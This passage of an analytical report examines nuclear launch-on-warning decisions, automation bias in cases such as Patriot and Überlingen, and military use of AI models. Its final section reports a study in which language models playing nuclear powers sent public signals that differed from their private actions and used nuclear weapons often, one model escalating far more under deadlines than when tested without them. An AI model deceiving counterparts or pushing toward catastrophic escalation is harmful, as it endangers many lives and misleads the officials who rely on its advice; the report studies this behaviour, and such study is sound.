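The threshold also varies with the act. If the harm from starting bomber engines on a false alarm is only 0.001 on the same scale, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and even the quiet-night alarm exceeds it. (This leaves out the danger that the other side sees the bombers and reacts.) In 1960 the National Security Council's Planning Board observed that bombers could return after takeoff but missiles could not, and doubted that the United States should fire missiles on a warning system's evidence alone. Under President Reagan's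 National Security Decision Directive 13 in the 1980s, the United States similarly would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but had to be ready to send up its recallable bombers.

### What waiting can buy

The formula treats waiting as a final choice, but an official may be able to wait three minutes and look again. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses a related decision, in which an intelligence analyst must either warn her principal now or wait until she knows more.

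For the vulnerable country, with W and M both at 100 and a crisis alarm at 83 per cent, the formula favours launching, with an expected loss of about 17. If the country first consults an independent second sensor and launches only on a confirmation, its expected loss falls to about 4, plus any loss from the delay. Waiting is worthwhile unless the delay adds more than about 12 to the expected loss. If the second sensor shares a fault with the first, that limit falls to about 4. A government therefore has more reason to wait when the second sensor is independent, even if its forces are vulnerable.

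However, leaders may not have even minutes to decide. Barrett and colleagues use earlier estimates of how long leaders would have to make an informed decision before a launch on warning. For an attack by intercontinental missiles, the best guess is about 20 minutes for American leaders and 16 for Russian ones. For submarine-launched missiles, it is about three minutes for the Americans and effectively zero for the Russians.

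Waiting until a warhead explodes would provide the strongest evidence of an attack. Burr (2001) recounts in *Launch on Warning* that the 1960 Planning Board wanted a reliable alarm that would report actual missile hits. Waiting for a hit nearly eliminates the risk of firing on a false alarm, but it is workable only for a government that can retaliate after the first explosions.

### The case for launch on warning

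Launch on warning is the opposite choice. American planners feared that increasingly accurate Soviet missiles could destroy Minuteman missiles in their fixed silos. The McDonnell Douglas analysts pointed out that if the United States launched the Minutemen during the half-hour or so of satellite warning, the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos, so their accuracy would not matter.

The stronger argument was about deterrence. Harold Brown, then at the California Institute of Technology, thought in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Such a policy is meant to lower the prior probability of an attack, so its benefit comes before any alarm sounds. That benefit depends only on what the adversary believes, so a government could have it without ever intending to launch, and some officials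 wanted that. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, recommended developing the capability but not announcing it as policy. They also thought preserving the missiles was not important enough to require so grave a commitment.

It is difficult for a government to appear ready to launch on warning without becoming ready to do it. To convince an adversary, it needs satellites, crews and procedures that would work. People who rehearse a response may also come to treat it as the normal one. Blair said he had practised launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

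### Odom's critique and its fate

Officials inside the government objected to launch on warning from the start. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, furiously told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the office. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official and no dove, said the policy would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. A 1978 Pentagon study acknowledged that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but concluded that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

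From 1 October 1979 the American nuclear war plan included an option to fire Minuteman missiles after a warning but before the first impact. Planners called it launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined in the same way as launch on warning. That autumn Odom urged Brzezinski to have it cancelled, for three reasons. He did not trust the warning system to establish that American missiles were under attack. Its targets were mostly silos that the Soviets would already have emptied, along with some conventional military targets, and striking them might provoke a major response. And if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them.

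Only Odom's first objection, which implies that p would not get high enough, is about false alarms. The other two would hold even if the warning were perfect. M is the loss that a prompt launch would prevent, and a launch that hits empty silos and wrecks the next attack prevents very little. A 1981 Pentagon study gave a further reason to think M was smaller than planners supposed. In one of its scenarios, leaders had three and a half minutes before missiles from submarines struck the command system. No combination of procedures would have let them assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time, so the option might have failed even if the president had wanted to use it.

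The National Security Archive objects that the false alarm a few weeks after Odom's memorandum showed how valuable the satellites and other sensors were for refuting a mistake. That is true, but refuting a false alarm is easier than confirming an attack to 99 per cent, so the episode does not answer his argument. His advice probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk. During the 1980s planners enlarged the option to include bombers and submarine missiles. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama questioned the quick-launch posture, but neither changed it as president.

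### Second-strike forces and automation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, applies the same reasoning to AI. He expects states with more confidence in their second-strike forces to be less likely to automate in dangerous ways, because a state that can certainly retaliate gains little from responding seconds faster (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). A state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first minutes has reason to adopt launch on warning, delegate launch authority in advance, or rely on fast software that it has not properly tested. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview, he says he worries more about North Korea than the United States.

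Lin likewise argues that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires considering the forces it would serve. He points out that a state without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a mistaken indication of attack would be less dangerous, though he takes no position on whether to scrap such missiles.

Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence to test his prediction does not yet exist. The American record also suggests that a secure second-strike force is not enough. The United States had missile submarines throughout the 1970s and still wrote launch on warning into its war plan, because officials worried about losing the Minutemen. Some officials argued that the submarines made this loss tolerable, but others feared how political leaders would behave in a crisis if they thought part of the force was vulnerable. Lin's narrower point fits this history better.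 If leaders consider the loss of a vulnerable weapon a disaster, they will treat M as high even if the country could retaliate without that weapon.

Horowitz's argument depends on states being confident that their forces could survive a first strike. AI could also weaken that confidence by making submarines and mobile launchers easier to track. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well soon, since launchers move before missiles arrive and underwater drones are hard to power and communicate with. But a government that believes its forces are vulnerable may start to hurry before anyone has shown that the tracking works.

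### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The most uncertain number is the prior. There has been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states, and *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, concludes that ordinary statistical methods are therefore woefully inadequate for estimating the chance of one. It uses Bayesian methods instead, in which a probability can express a degree of belief. These methods cannot supply the missing data, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that estimates from so little evidence may be "fuzzy". When Barrett and colleagues had to estimate how likely leaders would be to launch if a serious false alarm reached them in a crisis, they found no applicable case, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

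This uncertainty matters a great deal because two sensible advisers could put tonight's risk at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the table would then give them 5 per cent and 33 per cent after the same alarm. The method is therefore more useful for designing a warning system, or for finding out which assumption causes a disagreement, than for producing a number during a crisis.

Bayes' rule also needs error rates, and an adversary can change them. Unlike a cloud that happens to reflect sunlight, someone who forges evidence will choose whatever the official finds convincing. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or spoof warning algorithms. In slides for a talk called *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) lists the use of AI to expose decision-makers to disinformation among the dangers. Such disinformation could corrupt the prior as well as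 the alarm. A false report of war preparations and a false missile track are not independent evidence if the same forger can produce both.

Lastly, a crisis raises both the prior probability of attack and the chance of a false alarm. Blair found that NORAD, worried about sabotage, was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. An equipment failure that would be treated as a fault in quiet times would then count as an alarm. If such effects made false alarms ten times more common, the crisis alarm in the example would mean a 33 per cent chance of attack instead of 83 per cent. An official can also count the same tension twice if it leads NORAD to declare high confidence on the evidence of only one sensor and then leads her to find that declaration more believable.

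### What better warning software could add

AI could improve several of these numbers. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, which should reduce false tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a failing sensor. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think, provided they use it to check the alarm rather than launch sooner.

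Fewer false alarms would help much more than better detection. In the quiet-night example, raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes the probability that an alarm is true. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 5,000, raises it from 0.5 to about 5 per cent. Even then, about 19 alarms in 20 would be false, and operators who had heard how good the new system was might find that hard to believe.

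The improvement would also be hard to demonstrate. Operators would need about 15,000 nights, or 41 years, without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 in 5,000. Engineers can test more quickly on recorded data, but recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

Training data are scarce for a similar reason. Missile tests and space launches provide real examples of rockets, but nobody has a collection of real nuclear attacks, so developers must simulate them. A model trained this way learns what its designers think an attack looks like, so it might be especially likely to mistake a realistic exercise for an attack.

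In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz replies that human operators train on simulated data too, and that the useful comparison is with whoever did the job before. He also thinks a missile launch is a fairly distinct thing for an algorithm to learn. The comparison is fair for recognising a launch but less fair for deciding whether the launch is an attack. An officer can telephone a radar station or ask whether anyone is running a test, while a model can use such evidence only if its designers provided it.

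## When do people trust a machine too much, and when too little?

Bayes' rule shows how much weight an alarm deserves, but people under pressure may give it far more or far less. Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, tends to grow when the machine has worked well for people, while algorithm aversion, or trusting it too little, tends to grow when it has failed them or when a great deal depends on the answer. Most of the evidence on both comes from pilots, missile crews and members of the public.

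### Why people defer to machines

The usual reason for using a machine is to save effort, and an official who checked every output from scratch would save none. Some deference is therefore sensible, but it becomes automation bias when he skips a check that he had time to make and that the stakes justified.

A machine's good record makes a decision-maker more likely to skip checking its output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a machine can therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous, because fewer people are looking for them. Even people who know a product well can trust it too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, describes how Jon McNeill, then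 president of Tesla, tried out Autopilot in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving it. He wrote that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls.

People who leave a task to a reliable machine also get less practice at it, and may be unable to take over when the machine fails. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, something its automation normally prevented, and failed to recognise the stall among many warnings. The crash raised concern that highly protective automation was eroding pilots' skills.

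Following a machine also spreads the blame. An officer who accepts the machine's output shares the blame for a bad result with its designers and the commanders who told him to use it, but he bears it alone if he overrides the machine and is wrong.

### Why people refuse

People can lose trust in a machine after a single visible mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Whether this is unreasonable depends on the failure. NORAD's computers reported a false attack on 3 June 1980, and three days later officers had good reason to doubt them because the fault was still there. The false alarm would not have justified distrusting the satellites, which had worked.

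Repeated false alarms have a slower effect. In the last section's quiet-night example, officers would hear about 200 false alarms for every true one. An officer who learned to dismiss them would be right nearly every time, so his experience would never correct the habit.

It is hard to predict how high stakes will affect a leader's trust in a machine without knowing which mistake he expects to be blamed for. Research reviewed by Horowitz and Kahn finds that high stakes make people more cautious about algorithms, which might lead a national leader to reject a machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make it easier to refuse a recommendation to strike. But leaders may expect more blame for inaction. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, reports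 on a simulated nuclear crisis in which participants thought leaders would fear being remembered as hesitant, and so would prefer overreacting to a false signal to missing a real one.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults.

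Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds per picture and some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

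The main measure was how often people changed their answer after receiving advice, which they did 23 per cent of the time overall. Horowitz and Kahn estimated how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured with a short quiz and questions about familiarity with AI, programming, and use of AI products.

| Background in AI | Changed answer after AI advice: lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
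|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their reading, people who know least about AI are slightly averse to it. As knowledge increases, aversion gives way to automation bias, which then levels off among those who know most.

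The rise and fall are clear in the estimates, but the table does not give enough support for the labels "aversion" and "bias". Changing one's answer is a mistake only if the advice was wrong. And if 20 per cent counts as aversion among beginners, the 16 per cent among the most knowledgeable should count as stronger aversion. Accuracy is better evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased, so more knowledgeable people seemed better at choosing when to take the advice. However, only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on the two quiz questions, so the estimates for the highest levels of knowledge rest on very few people.

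Participants' confidence in their own skill mattered about as much as their knowledge of AI. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. But participants followed a well-trained human analyst's advice about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done themselves. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the machine, apparently because they expected a novice analyst to make more mistakes than unfinished software.

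Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. People with below-average general trust in AI hardly responded to the description. A government that publishes excellent test results for its software may therefore fail to persuade the officials who distrust the software most.

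### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could reveal the answer, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The paper estimates that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

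The paper reports almost no difference in algorithm aversion between cadets and the public. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than bias in both groups. This result is doubtful. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, so about 519 trials would have included AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, and the public's total matches in the same way. The rejection rates therefore seem to include people who had the right answer, heard the AI agree and sensibly kept it. The paper also acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

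This problem affects the finding on automation bias less, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer made a mistake. The cadets had also been right more often in practice, 77 per cent of the time against 52, so wrong advice would more often have contradicted a correct first answer. They still switched to wrong answers less often.

It is less clear what protected them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to military education and training with AI, while saying that they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, 72 per cent of these cadets were men against 43 per cent of the public sample, and all of them were preparing for careers in which such mistakes could kill people. They also took the survey three years after the public did, and in those years AI tools had become far more common. In the statistical model, being a West Point cadet predicted fewer errors, but background in AI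 did not, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the result. (The model looked for a straight-line effect, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn describe.)

The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, while this part of the public made almost no distinction. That seems sensible, but it could not have helped the cadets here because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

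### Patriot, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

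The crew did check the machine, but the check added almost nothing, because the lack of a reply was already one of the criteria that the computer used to classify missiles. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's own crew did not know about. The battery could also have sent an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

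The board also criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

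American investigators found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That may be fair to the crew, but it shows how little the rules did to discourage automation bias. The crew killed two allies by trusting the computer as the Army had asked them to, and hesitating would have gone against their training.

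Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter, bringing the deaths to three. An American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, traced the incidents to several failures, including poor identification equipment and weak links between air-defence systems. It also faulted Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

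This is the base-rate problem described in the last section. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles. Its actual record was better, but two of the eleven targets mentioned in the board's summary were friendly aircraft, and the other nine were missiles.

Having a person in the loop did not prevent this. Kahn and colleagues report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved firing at a target that the system had misidentified. The operators could refuse, but they had little evidence for doing so, and their training discouraged it.

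### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy has taught its crews to rely more on themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that several sailors help identify each radar track, and that a 1991 training manual warned crews that identification equipment might be faulty.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS Stark. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

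Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. The earlier account by Kahn and colleagues says, more cautiously, that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the officers read the altitude and disbelieved it, they needed more reason to trust Aegis. But if they expected an attack and misread or overlooked the altitude, they needed a clearer display, or someone whose only job was to read the altitude aloud.

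The case also shows that distrusting a machine does not make people cautious about using force. Petrov doubted a computer's report of an attack in 1983, while the Vincennes crew contradicted computer data that pointed to an airliner. The 1991 manual cast doubt on the equipment, yet it required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come.

### Überlingen, 2002

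On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the cargo jet's system told its pilots to descend. The cargo pilots obeyed their system but the Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

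A co-pilot in the Russian crew pointed out that the machine's instruction was to climb, but the controller, who normally kept aircraft apart, had given a conflicting order. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, explicitly required pilots to follow the collision system even when a controller says otherwise.

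This rule exists mainly because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate opposite manoeuvres, one up and one down, which works only if both crews comply. The controller in Zurich had no display of their instructions, so he could unknowingly send one aircraft into the path of the other. Pilots who receive conflicting instructions have no time to work out which is right, and two crews who each reason sensibly might still choose the same direction.

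The rule also made sense for this kind of machine. The system has a narrow task, to prevent a collision in the next half-minute or so, and nobody disputes that aim. Engineers had tested it extensively and airlines had used it for years. It gives advice often enough for pilots and engineers to learn from real cases, and pilots rehearse their responses in simulators. A needless climb does very little harm.

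Other aviation rules that require people to defer to a machine share these features. American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Perry World House quotes the flight manual, which tells the pilot to try to "remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch.

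A machine with a narrow task can still be dangerous if its users don't understand it. Boeing added software to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the software's risks. Tests of a machine therefore have to include the people who will use it, with the knowledge they will have in practice.

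### Would the same rule suit a national leader?

The case for deferring to a machine is strongest in missile detection, a fairly narrow task that engineers can test on real launches. Deciding how to respond is a much broader task because it depends on aims that a government's own ministers may disagree about.

Leaders also lack the frequent feedback that pilots get from rehearsing hundreds of encounters and hearing about real ones from colleagues. A president may never face a serious missile alarm, and no president has seen how a recommendation to retaliate against a nuclear attack turns out.

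Aviation is also easier because both crews want to avoid a collision. An adversary may want to deceive a government's machine, or may have its own machine that recommends striking first. At Überlingen the danger arose because only one crew followed its machine, but two hostile states could be in danger if both followed theirs and each machine treated the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack.

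A leader could reasonably adopt a rule of following the machine on limited protective steps, such as moving to a shelter or calling key officials to the telephone, when several independent sensors agree. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false, and they leave the larger decision open. But planners would have to consider how an adversary might react to any step it could see.

### What reduces the two errors

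Training has the best evidence, though it is not strong. Training may explain the West Point results, but so may selection or motivation. The accidents show that training can also make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite critics who said that the Army's air-defence training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot crews learned to trust the system without question. Navy crews learned to doubt their equipment, but one of them still shot down Flight 655.

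Simply telling people to trust machines more, or to trust them less, is therefore unlikely to work. They need practice at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones, and Patriot crews had too little of it. A government would need to run exercises in which the machine is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that teams do badly if they always accept or always reject its output. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for more operator control over Patriot and said this would require new software and displays as well as new training.

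A machine could also show how uncertain it is. The descriptions of advisers in the two experiments did this crudely. The cadets used them, but the matched members of the public and the people with little trust in AI mostly did not. A more detailed display could backfire. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that graphs and confidence intervals made the AI's outputs seem credible even when nobody could see the reasoning behind them. They also worried that leaders might treat an estimate of likelihood as objective truth, and might take more risks if the stated probability of conflict was low.

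Explanations have a similar weakness. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point paper found that overly simple or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. An official would probably benefit more from seeing which sensors had detected nothing than from seeing "87 per cent confidence" in large type.

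Another proposal is to have officials form a judgement before they see the machine's. This should help, because an official who has written down her own estimate can see how far the machine has moved her, and the two estimates are closer to independent. But the experiments with aircraft cannot show whether it works, because every participant who received advice had already committed to an answer. It might also increase algorithm aversion, since people who have stated a view tend to defend it. Forming a separate judgement also takes time in a crisis, so it may be more practical for officials to write down in advance what evidence would convince them.

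A leader can also assign dissent by ordering someone to argue against the prevailing view. Pogrebna and Paul's participants said that hierarchy silences objections and that reopening a provisional consensus feels socially risky. Someone ordered to object avoids that risk, but colleagues who know she is playing a role may discount what she says. The co-pilot at Überlingen raised the right objection without being assigned to, but it changed nothing because the crew had no clear rule for acting on it. An objection probably needs to trigger a required action, such as calling a second radar station before the discussion can continue.

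The workshop did try a related measure, automated warnings that appeared at points where bias might enter but made no recommendations. Participants went through the same simulated crisis three times: first with ordinary information, then with added AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with the disruption plus the warnings. The findings are participants' reflections rather than measured effects, so they are more useful for designing a test of such warnings than for deciding whether to adopt them.

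### How far do these results apply to heads of government?

Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants partly by arguing that fairly junior military personnel would identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. This is a good argument for applying the results to operators, but it gives little support for applying them to presidents. Participants had seconds to look at a picture, nothing serious depended on the answer, and another picture followed whatever they chose. The main measure also gave equal weight to mistaking a friend for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend, which no government would do. And the experiments tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is how automation bias could lead to a missed attack.

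The percentages should therefore not be applied to a cabinet room, though some of the patterns may carry over. Leaders usually hear a machine's output from an officer or adviser instead of reading it on a screen. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the well-trained human analyst was the only adviser that skilled participants followed as often as unskilled participants did. If that holds for leaders, a machine's claim may become more persuasive when a general repeats it, particularly if he does not say where it came from. Similarly, the workshop's participants found that confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did.

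The effect of a leader's confidence is harder to predict. Participants who had done well in practice relied less on advice, and politicians who reach high office tend to trust their own judgement. But the participants had learned from feedback that they were good at the task. A leader would almost certainly have had no such feedback on his reading of missile alarms, so his confidence in it would be no reason to overrule the machine.

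Pogrebna and Paul's most worrying observation is that participants trusted AI selectively. They described accepting its outputs when these matched the group's view and setting them aside when they did not. One said an output "confirmed what we were already thinking". The participants were younger security professionals, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, so this is suggestive evidence about leaders at best. Someone who behaves this way shows both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same meeting, depending on the machine's output. For such a leader, the machine would add confidence but little information, and making it more accurate would do little to help. An adviser assigned to dissent would then sometimes have to defend the machine's output against the group's view.

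## How do current AI systems behave as advisers in a crisis?

The machines in the last section gave short outputs, such as an aircraft's identity or an instruction to climb. A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. It can give an official several pages of argument about what an adversary wants and how to respond. Armed forces already use these models to analyse intelligence and plan strikes. Most of the evidence on how they handle the larger question of whether to escalate comes from simulated crises, and the results conflict.

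### What governments use now

The main public case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools were sifting data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any system.

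Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a sworn statement in an environmental lawsuit over the gas turbines at a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The US Department of Justice used the statement to defend the turbines. According to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), Stanley said the military was using xAI's model, Grok, within Project Maven, its AI-assisted targeting programme. He also said Maven's software had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

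These two statements do not establish that Grok was used in those particular strikes. Maven first ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that its forces were still using Claude in the war. Stanley also had a reason to emphasise Grok, since the brief argued that the data centre was vital to national security. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

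Accounts of Claude's role in Maven are press claims. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which two unnamed people said that Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not respond to the newspaper, and both Anthropic and Palantir, which built Maven's software, declined to comment. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported that the software also recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for strikes. The Wall Street Journal listed "intelligence assessments" among Claude's tasks, but a column in The Business Times, *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026), complains that nobody has disclosed what this meant in practice.

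All of this concerns how to fight a war that a president had already decided to start. None of these reports describes a model advising President Trump on whether to attack. The known case of a head of government consulting a model is much tamer. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on running the country, as Min (2025) reports in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*

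The difference between planning and advising a leader matters because a system can do well at one and contribute nothing to the other. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, yet almost nine months into the war Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring success. Erskine and Miller expect the use of AI to extend to the decision to go to war, though they acknowledge this is still speculation.

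### Nuclear crisis games between models

To study that decision, researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

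On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

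In 95 per cent of the games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and demonstrations. Payne counted nuclear use separately.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

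The percentages in the last column rest on very few cases. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. In its two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war itself, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. The first column is more striking because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

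Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Without a deadline, it played six sides, used tactical nuclear weapons as only one of them, and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose the expanded nuclear campaign as time ran out. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. If deadlines do have this effect, an agency could test a model without a deadline, find it restrained, and get very different advice in a real crisis.

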